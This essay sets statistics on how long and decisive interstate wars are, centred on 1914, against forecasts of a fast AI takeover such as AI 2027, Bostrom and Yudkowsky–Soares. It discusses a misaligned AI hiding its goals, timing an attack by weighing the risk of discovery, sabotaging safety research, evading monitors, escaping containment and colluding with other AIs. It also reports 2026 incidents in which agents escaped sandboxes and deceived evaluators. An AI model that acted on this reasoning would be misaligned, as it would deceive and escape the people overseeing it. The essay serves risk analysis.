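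Argentina would have been right to expect a short war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but it lost after about ten weeks of fighting. Germany's attack on France in 1940 is harder to classify because the quick victory was part of a long war that Germany lost.

Quick, complete victories are much rarer than short wars. Slantchev classified his 104 wars by their outcome for the state that started them. It won outright in 26, made gains in 37, made concessions in 30 and was defeated in 11. At most a quarter of the wars, then, gave the initiator the quick, complete victory that the Schlieffen Plan was meant to give Germany. *How wars end* (2022), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, reports that only 21 per cent of the 63 interstate wars between 1946 and 2005 had a decisive outcome.

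Slantchev found that initiators tended to do worse the longer a war lasted, and *How initiators end their wars*, the published version of his study, reports the same result. He argues that initiators learn about their opponents by fighting them. An opponent who is still fighting after a year is probably stronger or more determined than the initiator had thought, so the initiator has to offer better terms. His finding gives some support to the German planners who thought their chances would shrink as the war went on.

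### How often the attacker wins

Attackers used to win more often. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, examined 79 wars between 1815 and 1991 and found that the initiator won 55 per cent of them. Initiators won 73 per cent of the wars up to 1900 and 43 per cent of those afterwards, including only 33 per cent of the 23 wars since 1945. A general in 1914 who had studied the previous century could have found good precedents for attacking, although many of those victories were over much weaker opponents.

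Superior strength helped initiators less than one might expect. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62 per cent of their wars, while other initiators won about half. Those with a smaller advantage won slightly less often than those that were weaker than their targets.

These percentages depend on who counts as the initiator. One widely used database lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War, because it records whichever state took the first military action in a dispute. Lindley and Schildkraut rejected that method and mostly counted the state that wanted to change the existing order as the initiator. Other methods would have put the overall success rate from 46 to 62 per cent.

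The underlying records have problems too. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) checked the 95 wars in the Correlates of War list and found that more than 30 per cent needed revisions to the participants, the initiator, the outcome or whether the war belonged on the list. Figures on who wins are therefore less reliable than figures on how long wars last.

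Lindley and Schildkraut treat a lost war as a sign that the initiator miscalculated. This is reasonable for governments that expected to win, but a general who knowingly accepted a 37 per cent chance of victory would usually lose without having misjudged anything.

The political scientist Lebow found that states that started wars since 1648 won only about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. His later book, *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), examines the decisions behind 88 wars and military interventions since 1945. He finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them and in almost all the failures. Leaders misjudged the other side's strength or determination, and often planned only for the opening stage. In many cases they ignored better information.

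Judging how much miscalculation contributes to failure also requires knowing how common it is among successes. If half of the 88 cases had failed, about half of the successes must also have involved miscalculation to bring the total to three-quarters. If two-thirds had failed, only about a quarter of the successes would have to have involved it. Miscalculation is also easier to see after a defeat, and Lebow accepts that some errors become apparent only in retrospect. His findings are strongest where leaders never seriously estimated the costs, because a historian can check that without relying on the outcome.

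### What makes some wars long

Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, found that military strategy, terrain and the two sides' capabilities mattered more to how long a war lasted than their forms of government. They also found that mobilisation and strategic surprise, which Europe's general staffs had put enormous effort into before 1914, had little effect on average.

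Slantchev and Weisiger also find that rough terrain lengthens wars. Weisiger finds that wars of rapid manoeuvre are shorter than wars of attrition, and guerrilla wars longer. This finding is of limited use to a forecaster, because armies cannot always fight as they planned. Germany and France both intended to manoeuvre in 1914, but by December they were fighting a war of attrition.

The evidence on whether wars between equally strong sides last longer is mixed. Slantchev found that wars lasted longer when the two sides had armies of similar size, which he takes as a sign that neither could tell beforehand who would win. Equality in population had no clear effect. Weisiger used a broader index that includes industry and military spending, and found no significant link between relative strength and the length of a war. But he found that wars with a great power on each side tended to be longer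 and deadlier, though not in every version of his analysis.

His main explanation is what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a declining state distrusts a rising rival's promises. Fearon explained preventive wars the same way. A compromise would leave the rival free to go on rising, so the declining state keeps fighting until it has removed the danger or can no longer resist. The state it attacked may decide that such an aggressor will break any agreement, and refuse to negotiate.

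Nobody can measure fear of decline directly, so Weisiger used the change in the two sides' relative strength over the ten years before each war. When the change was small, his model predicts a median length of under two months, with about 6 per cent of wars lasting more than a year. After a large change, it predicts a median of about half a year, with more than a third of wars lasting over a year and about a quarter lasting over two. The effect is statistically significant in many versions of the model that include terrain and his other control variables, but not when he leaves them out.

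Large shifts in strength also raise the predicted chance that a war ends in conquest rather than a settlement, from just over 5 per cent to more than 50. The chance that one side tries a risky strategy of manoeuvre rises from about 5 per cent to 35. States that fear decline want a complete victory, so they accept plans that might bring one quickly or fail badly. The German General Staff of 1914 fits this description rather well. Its fear of Russia made a bold plan attractive, and also made a compromise harder to reach once the plan had failed.

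Weisiger argues that wars caused by mutual optimism can be long or intense but not both, because heavy fighting soon shows which side was wrong. If so, optimism may have helped start the First World War, but it is unlikely to explain on its own why the war lasted so long.

None of these models predicts individual wars very precisely. Half of Slantchev's predictions were off by more than 3.8 months, which is a large error when the median war lasts less than six months. The worst prediction was off by nearly eight years. Bennett and Stam later corrected errors in the accuracy they had reported for their own model. In *Revisiting predictions of war duration*, they found that the model still does better than a naive forecast.

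### A forecast for August 1914

A forecaster could use Slantchev's estimates to move from wars in general to a war between two evenly matched coalitions. He would start with the median war length of 5.6 months. If war lengths are spread around that median as they are in Slantchev's model, about 27 per cent of wars should last more than a year, close to Weisiger's actual figure of 28 per cent.

In the model, a war between armies of exactly the same size lasts about 3.2 times as long as a hopeless mismatch. Suppose that in a typical war one army is three times the size of the other, which is halfway along Slantchev's scale. A war between equal armies would then last about 1.8 times (the square root of 3.2) as long as the typical one. Allowing for equal strength therefore raises the median length to 10 months and the chance of a war lasting more than a year to 44 per cent.

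Each additional state in a war makes it about 15 per cent longer. If a typical war involves three states, the seven fighting in early August 1914 would raise the median length to nearly 18 months. Such a war would have a 62 per cent chance of lasting more than a year and about a 20 per cent chance of lasting more than 51 months, compared with 5 per cent for wars in general.

The result is rough. The multiplier for equal strength could plausibly be anywhere from barely above 1 to about 3, and Weisiger finds no clear effect from either equal strength or the number of states. The open country of Belgium and northern France would also shorten the forecast. Slantchev's data include the First World War and many later wars, which nobody in 1914 could have used. Still, a forecaster who reasoned this way would have thought a war of more than a year more likely than not, but would have given four-to-one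 odds against one as long as the First World War.

He should also have revised his forecast as the fighting continued. By 10 October 1914, a month after the German retreat from the Marne, the war had lasted 74 days. For wars that last that long, freerangestats.info estimates a median total length of 261 days, which leaves 187 more, compared with the 139 expected at the start of a war. On these figures, the war had an even chance of lasting beyond mid-April 1915 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting beyond mid-May 1919.

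## The case for expecting a fast and decisive AI takeover

Some AI researchers think misaligned AI systems could defeat humanity faster and more completely than states usually defeat each other. "Fast" can refer to how quickly AI abilities grow, how long the AI spends preparing, or how long the open conflict lasts. The best-known scenarios combine a long, quiet preparation with a very short conflict.

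### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the basic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

Bostrom thought that whether anyone gains such a lead depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days, the leading project will probably finish before its nearest rival has begun. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy the leader. A takeoff of months or years might or might not give one project such a lead.

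One objection is that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom replied that human leaders had reasons for restraint that an AI might lack. They were unsure of success, had moral scruples, and needed many other people to cooperate.

He also sketched a possible takeover in which the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, and acts openly only once it is strong enough that resistance is hopeless.

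### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) turned this outline into *AI 2027*, a story with dated events, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the story.

In the story, a fictional American company automates all its programming in March 2027. Each AI then speeds up the research that produces the next one. By September the company's latest model has goals of its own and hides them. Staff notice warning signs, but an oversight committee votes six to four to carry on, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. By December the company has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

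For the next two years, life seems to improve. Governments give the AI more and more authority, robots build factories that build more robots, and the American and Chinese AIs secretly strike a bargain. In mid-2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills almost everyone. (In an alternative ending, the committee slows down and humans stay in control.)

| What "fast" refers to | In *AI 2027* | Duration |
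|---|---|---|
| Growth in ability | From automated programming to superintelligence | 9 months |
| Preparation | From superintelligence to the attack | About 2½ years |
| Open conflict | The attack itself | Hours for most victims |

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained why the AI waits so long in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He put the point of no return in late 2027. After that the AI is "not in a rush", because waiting carries little risk and lets it make sure it can survive without humans. He also thought it less likely than not that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. Humanity could therefore lose control permanently without a war.

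The preparation depends on how fast an AI could build up industry. Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario to make it more readable, cites Willow Run as a precedent in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. This American factory was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. The scenario assumes that a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander admits he is sceptical.

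### How the forecast has changed

The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. At publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for such powerful AI, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028, and it later slipped to about 2030.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the estimates for the "automated coder" closer again. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

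In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also made very fast takeoffs somewhat less likely in its model, because developers have to train an AI before it can benefit from better software. The group said its biggest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI, though it wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure this. It also acknowledged that China had apparently not merged its leading AI projects, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not seem to have reached the level of security the scenario gave its leading company.

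Lifland's median estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence is now two years, but he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it will take more than ten years. The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though in July its members proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction.

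### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They are much more confident about this outcome than about when it will happen. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents it as the one easy prediction about the technology's future. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win but not which moves will be played.

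The chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on conflict with a superintelligence is titled "We'd Lose". The publisher's description, on Schweitzer Online, says that a superintelligence "would crush us". *Resources for Chapter 6*, the book's online supplement, calls trying to counter or contain one "a dicey affair".

According to SuperSummary, part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, a fictional AI that a company named Galvanic has just finished training. Sable also takes its time. It escapes, hides, works through people who don't know what they are helping, and makes humanity dependent on AI while it still needs humans.

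Critics at the company Mechanize complained that the book relies on vague theory and parables rather than evidence. *LessWrong* readers discussed their complaint under the heading *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Lawfare's reviewer thought the book left open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The chess comparison does not settle this, because chess players start with the same pieces, while a newly built superintelligence would start with no army, factories or legal authority and would have to acquire them or win without them.

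### A large gap in ability, widened by speed and numbers

The case for a decisive victory starts with the claim that AI could get very far ahead before anyone reacted. In the scenario, the American company's AIs have made its algorithms research 25 times as fast by August 2027. Its Chinese rival is two months behind, which at that pace equals about four years of ordinary progress on algorithms.

Kokotajlo had made a more general version of this argument in a 2019 essay, *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which argued that the same lead matters more when technology is advancing faster. A country that once needed a 30-year lead to dominate its rivals might need only a three-year lead when progress is ten times as fast. One reader replied that even the German army of 1939 could not have conquered the Europe of 1910, because it would have won its battles and then run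 out of fuel, which the industry of 1910 could not have supplied.

AI systems can also work faster than people and make copies of themselves. In the scenario, 300,000 copies are running at about 50 times human speed in September 2027, which gives them the thinking time of 15 million people. But research on algorithms speeds up only about 50 times, because the copies must wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

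Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* argues that this shortage of computing power would slow research far more than the scenario assumes. In the scenario, the company has 200,000 AI programmers in spring 2027 and about 5 million top-end chips for experiments, or 25 chips per programmer. The reviewer would rather have fewer programmers and more experiments. He expects automated programming to make research between 20 per cent and three times faster. The scenario has it four times faster, so the two estimates are not very far apart at this stage. The reviewer is more doubtful about the scenario's later gains, which are much larger and build on one another.

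He also doubts that better AI would give one country a decisive advantage, since new weapons would have to overcome existing deterrents. But Alexander thinks that superintelligence would be decisive "in the same sense as nukes", and that a country about to come second might therefore attack the leader's data centres.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thought AI could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he asked readers to imagine AIs with human-like planning skills working together against humanity. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. His argument depends on many AIs coordinating, so evidence against a sudden leap in intelligence does not refute it.

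### Hiding until victory is likely

A misaligned AI that revealed itself too early would give people a chance to shut it down. Lifland thinks such an AI would usually do better to stay with its developer, though many writers have imagined it escaping to avoid that risk. The leading companies own most advanced chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind the AIs still inside those companies, and someone might notice it. An AI that stayed and seemed trustworthy could end up advising the company and then the government.

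The AI would also have to pass its goals on to its successors. In the scenario, it sabotages its developer's safety research and secretly designs the next model to serve its own interests. Lifland admits that an AI might also find it hard to align a successor, and that an AI that could not do so might try to escape early because it would have little to lose.

How long an AI would wait depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of success if it acts now and 95 per cent if it waits a year, but discovery during that year would ruin its plans. If the risk of discovery is 5 per cent, waiting gives it about a 90 per cent chance overall, so it should wait. If the risk is 20 per cent, waiting gives it only 76 per cent, so it should act now.

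A very short conflict is therefore most likely when monitoring is poor. Better monitoring might stop an attack, or provoke an earlier and weaker one that people would have a better chance of surviving. Other companies' AIs could help to expose an AI that was planning an attack if they were trustworthy, but if they were misaligned too, they might cooperate with it, as the Chinese AI does in the scenario.

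Yudkowsky and Soares add that people would have no second chance. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to take over. They can't be sure that the same methods will work on an AI that is strong enough, and if the methods fail, there may be nobody left who can correct them. Bostrom, describing what he called the treacherous turn, argued that a weak AI has good reason to behave well whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong.

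This argument is weaker if less capable AIs try to seize power first and fail, because people would then get a warning and some practice. The AI in the scenario does get caught, but the evidence is ambiguous and the committee explains it away.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo also examined three cases from the early sixteenth century in which a small group overcame much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

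Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian, thought the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents' but not vastly better. They also knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled among themselves. He concluded that a small force with modest advantages in technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a large region quickly. If so, an AI might not need an overwhelming lead to take over.

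Historians give the conquerors less credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises local allies and disease. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought beside Cortés in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, after smallpox had spread through the city. One determined city-state could probably have destroyed his force before he reached Aztec territory. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war. Kokotajlo later accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

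Albuquerque is a better example in one respect, because he had no help from new diseases. But he failed to take Aden in 1513, and the Portuguese mostly held ports while powerful Asian states ruled inland. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans in this period often depended on local rulers' tolerance and had no general military superiority.

The importance of allies doesn't entirely undermine the comparison, since an AI might also exploit human divisions, as one does in *AI 2027* by playing on the rivalry between the United States and China. A bigger weakness is that the comparison includes only three men who succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Without a count of such failures, the three conquests show that a small force can win but not how often it does.

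The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are also poor evidence for a brief conflict. Aztec forces drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, inflicting heavy losses, and he needed another year to take it. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured the emperor.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The most striking evidence about speed comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. That makes 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to 440 years of full-time work, in under four days. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies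 having seen.)

This result supports the claim that large numbers of AIs can work together on a hard problem faster than any human team. It is much weaker evidence about their power over the physical world. A computer can check a proof, so the agents could discard any number of bad ideas without wasting materials or waiting for anyone's permission.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. CNN reported in early October that the system's function was still unknown (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Working out the function takes laboratory experiments, which extra copies of an AI cannot speed up the way they speed up a database search.

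Evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development is mixed. In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which points to May 2028. But he also mentioned a study that measured a speed-up as low as 1.04 times, which he treats as roughly a lower bound. Starting from that figure, the same calculation points to the spring of 2030.

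Inventing new methods is harder for AI models than programming. In October 2026 *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported a test of whether two models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one. Their methods achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

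As for concealment, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The models were following instructions, so the tests are evidence of ability, not of hostile goals.

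Secretly influencing people looks harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) that a chatbot covertly arguing against users' opinions shifted those opinions by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. This matters because the AI in *AI 2027* at first needs people to approve its plans and build its factories. But it gains their trust mainly by being useful, which the experiment did not test.

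People can also switch these systems off. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026 after one gained limited internet access. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This helps only if someone notices the problem and decides to use the control, and in *AI 2027* the committee decides not to.

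Physical construction is still slow, even for companies with enormous budgets. The International Energy Agency found in November 2026 that grid connection delays and power equipment shortages were holding back new data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. A superintelligence might find ways around such delays, but no result from 2026 shows how quickly.

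## Whether forecasts of fast AI takeover repeat the errors of 1914

An AI that wanted to seize control would need factories and power stations, and these take time to build. The German army had a similar problem in 1914, when its plan to beat France in six weeks depended on railways and horses that could not keep up. The comparison suggests an argument against forecasts of a fast AI takeover:

1. Germany failed to win quickly because its enemies had deadly firepower, reserves, allies and time to adapt, while its own supplies fell behind.
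2. People who forecast a fast AI takeover neglect obstacles of the same kind.
3. Forecasts of quick victory that neglect these obstacles deserve little confidence.

The 1914 campaign supports the first premise well, although some German planners knew about these obstacles and attacked anyway. The second premise is much more doubtful, because an AI might not face the obstacles in the same form.

### Critics who draw on the history of war

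Michael O'Hanlon compares AI with the Schlieffen Plan in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*. He argues that wars often begin when an aggressor thinks a new technology offers a quick, fairly easy victory. Germany's excellent railways and strong industry made it overconfident in 1914, and he fears that AI could do the same to a government today. His other examples include Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022.

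Nearly all the wars O'Hanlon lists went badly for the attacker. He accepts that rapid victories sometimes happen, but his list doesn't show how often, and most wars between states are short. He also warns only about a "partial advantage in AI", whereas people who forecast a takeover usually have a much larger advantage in mind.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a more detailed case but mentions the First World War only in passing, as an example of generals who failed to adapt. Big Think's *Hyperwar* also compares the slow response to firepower in that war with the changes armies will have to make because of AI. All three discuss states that use AI as a weapon. Applying the lessons of 1914 to an AI that fights for itself goes beyond what any of them argues.

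### The limits of cleverness and speed

Weisiger argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Suppose a general has one reserve force and tosses a coin to decide which of two roads it will guard. If an attack succeeds only on the unguarded road, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will fail half the time. An attacker who needs three such successes in a row has a one-in-eight chance.

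James Fearon also uses coin tosses in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), but he notes that the result may stay secret only until the general issues his orders. An AI that could read those orders would know which road to take. And a general who did not expect an attack would not toss a coin.

Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even netting. Weapons also do not last long against a well-armed enemy, so Weisiger expects that even an army directed by a very advanced AI could fight only as fast as its factories replaced its losses.

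Developing new weapons takes more than good ideas. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. An AI could probably shorten the design work and avoid many budget disputes, but it would still need materials, precision machinery and tests. A germ that looks deadly in a simulation may fail in living people, and an attacker who relied on surprise could not run a large trial first.

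Weisiger adds that winning battles does not guarantee control of a country, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. People who suspected that an AI was feeding them propaganda might resist even harder. This is a good argument about conquerors who want to govern, but it applies less to an AI that only wanted people out of its way.

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle for a state that hopes to use AI to dominate others. To escape retaliation, it would have to destroy almost all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could be confident of succeeding, because thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal. If an attack had only 100 independent steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of working, the whole attack would have a 37 per cent chance of working. At 99.9 per cent per step, that chance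 would rise to 90 per cent.

But Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening an enemy's cities, and an AI may have none. It would need data centres, but these may be in human cities, so destroying them could kill the people the weapons were meant to protect.

Fearon also complains that debates about superintelligence can turn into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone proposes disconnecting nuclear controls from the internet, someone else can imagine an AI that brainwashes the officers in charge. He would rather ask what no intelligence could do, such as break the laws of physics or predict the results of very complex events.

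The AI researcher Abram Demski took the opposite view in an online discussion of *AI 2027*. He expects a superintelligence to find a better method than any that people can think of, so he thinks showing that one method would fail proves little. That is a fair reason not to rely on a single defence, but a forecaster who gives the AI whatever ability it needs to get round each obstacle has assumed that it will win.

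### Defenders with AI of their own

The French used railways to assemble a new army near Paris in 1914, although railways were supposed to give Germany a quick victory. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects AI to help defenders in a similar way, though he does not mention 1914. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet medicine in the same scenario advances far enough to cure cancer and ageing by 2029.

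The scenario ends with biological weapons that spread quietly through the world's cities. Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune responses by 1.5, which multiply to 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to at most one, too few for an outbreak to grow. His figures are rough guesses, and the calculation assumes that people use all three measures almost everywhere.

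He is similarly hopeful about computer security. An attacker with the only superintelligent tool for finding bugs would find many, but if software companies had such tools too, they could fix the bugs before release. He also wants people to have their own AI systems, loyal to them, that would help them recognise manipulation.

These defences work only if local authorities that the hostile AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot disable everyone's defences at once, and people still want to protect themselves.

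Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that he could imagine "something more like a messy war" than the clean strike in the scenario. He and his co-authors had kept the scenario simple partly to save space. But he asked who would build the defences if every leading AI was misaligned. Such AIs could make a show of funding many protective projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

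Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-enabled coups, thought people might notice if an AI withheld good defensive ideas. A company could ask human experts for their fifty best ideas and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had left out an excellent one, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that experts would disagree about which ideas were best, so staff who became suspicious would struggle to persuade their colleagues.

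They also disagreed about how much of a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought a six-month gap was manageable, because an AI planning a takeover would need years to build its physical infrastructure. In the scenario, research is 25 times faster by August 2027, so six months would bring more than twelve years of ordinary progress on algorithms. Construction would still take as long as it does now, unless robots had made it faster too.

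Other AI systems might help the attacker. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who has worked with Davidson, expects several misaligned AIs to combine against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might do better by betraying the others to people for a reward. German leaders faced a similar question before 1914 and wrongly expected other countries to stand aside or join them. But those countries had their own armies and valued their independence, whereas AIs trained on similar data by similar methods might have more in common with one another than with people.

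In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He doubts that people prepare defences before they need them. Events before 1914 support him, since governments had Bloch's warnings but still made few plans to feed their populations. They improvised once the war began, and had time to do so because no great power collapsed in the first few months.

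### Where the comparison with 1914 breaks down

The great powers of 1914 had similar weapons and armies of roughly equal quality. Attackers did win quickly where the sides were less equal, as in Serbia in 1915 and Romania in 1916. If an AI became far stronger than its opponents, Romania's defeat might be a better guide than the Battle of the Marne. Romania and Serbia had powerful allies who kept fighting, but humanity would have none unless some AI systems took its side.

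A new AI, however, would start with almost no physical power and would have to acquire it. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits about two and a half years while people help it build an industrial base. The second premise of the argument is therefore wrong about the best-known scenario, at least about supplies. Germany's generals could not have waited like this, because they thought their position was getting worse and they needed to call up millions of men, which no country could hide for long.

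An AI that waits may also be able to act before anyone realises that a conflict has begun. Most of the obstacles that stopped Germany in 1914 were things its enemies did in response. France ordered general mobilisation on the same day as Germany. French reservists reported for duty and Britain sent an army because everybody knew there was a war. If officials thought an AI's new factories were an ordinary investment, nobody would call up reserves or look for allies.

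An AI's dependence on the human economy is a stronger reason to doubt that it could attack early. It needs chips, electricity and repairs, and people provide nearly all of these. When the blockade cut off Germany's imports, the country had its own chemists, miners and factory workers to find substitutes. An AI that cut itself off from human workers would have no population of its own to replace them. This dependence would protect people less as machines became able to run mines, power stations and chip plants without them.

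### Goldstein's bargaining model and its limit

Even if an AI and humanity had conflicting goals, both might prefer a deal to a destructive war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to this possibility, focusing on AIs that have roughly human-level power and can reason about what their opponents will do.

Goldstein thinks a deal between people and an AI would be unusually hard to reach. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its odds of winning a war, and the two sides have never fought. An AI would probably also keep getting stronger, so people could not trust it to honour a bargain made today. The usual limits on war might not work either, because governments spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, and an AI may have no civilians.

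He expects people to be overconfident, and some might be certain of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war would destroy a fifth of it, and the AI puts its chance of victory at 50 per cent. People who are sure they will win expect 80 from fighting, while the AI expects 40. Together they demand 120, more than the prize is worth, so no deal is possible. A deal would be possible only if war destroyed at least a third of the prize.

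In this example, the people who expect to easily switch off the AI have the short-war illusion. Goldstein does not make this comparison, but cites the First World War as a war that Germany may have started to stop Russia from growing stronger. In his model, humanity is the declining power and might attack first for the same reason.

Goldstein says that strategic models of this kind do not apply if the AI is dramatically stronger, just as people do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of the prize, it would expect to get about 98 per cent of the prize by fighting. A deal could still exist in theory, but it would leave people with less than 2 per cent, and they would have no obvious way to enforce it.

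The comparison with 1914 has much the same limit. It fits best when each side can seriously hurt the other, and people who forecast a fast takeover think an AI could pass through that stage quickly or unnoticed.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A recent failure at OpenAI gives some idea of how quickly people can react. On 20 September 2026 the company was training an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of website addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

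OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They stopped the run after two and a half hours, Wu Hanying reported for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). OpenAI then closed the gap in two layers of its defences and paused work on its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed.

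This was fast by human standards, but two and a half hours would feel like five days to an AI thinking at 50 times human speed, as in *AI 2027*. That is longer than the head start a government could gain by mobilising first in July 1914. However, faster thinking does not speed up networks or factories. Nothing suggests that this agent was planning a takeover.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the pause was the company's second in three months. In July, OpenAI had admitted that agents in its security tests had broken into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI considered the September incident less serious, and its staff caught it quickly, which is some evidence that defenders can learn.

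Incidents at Anthropic are less reassuring. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes three cases in which mistakes in the test set-up let Claude models reach real servers on the internet. Anthropic disclosed them after reviewing more than 141,000 security test runs. Two affected companies noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI could warn others because they kept records of what their AIs did. An AI that could alter or evade those records would be much harder to catch.

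### What a failed takeover could cost

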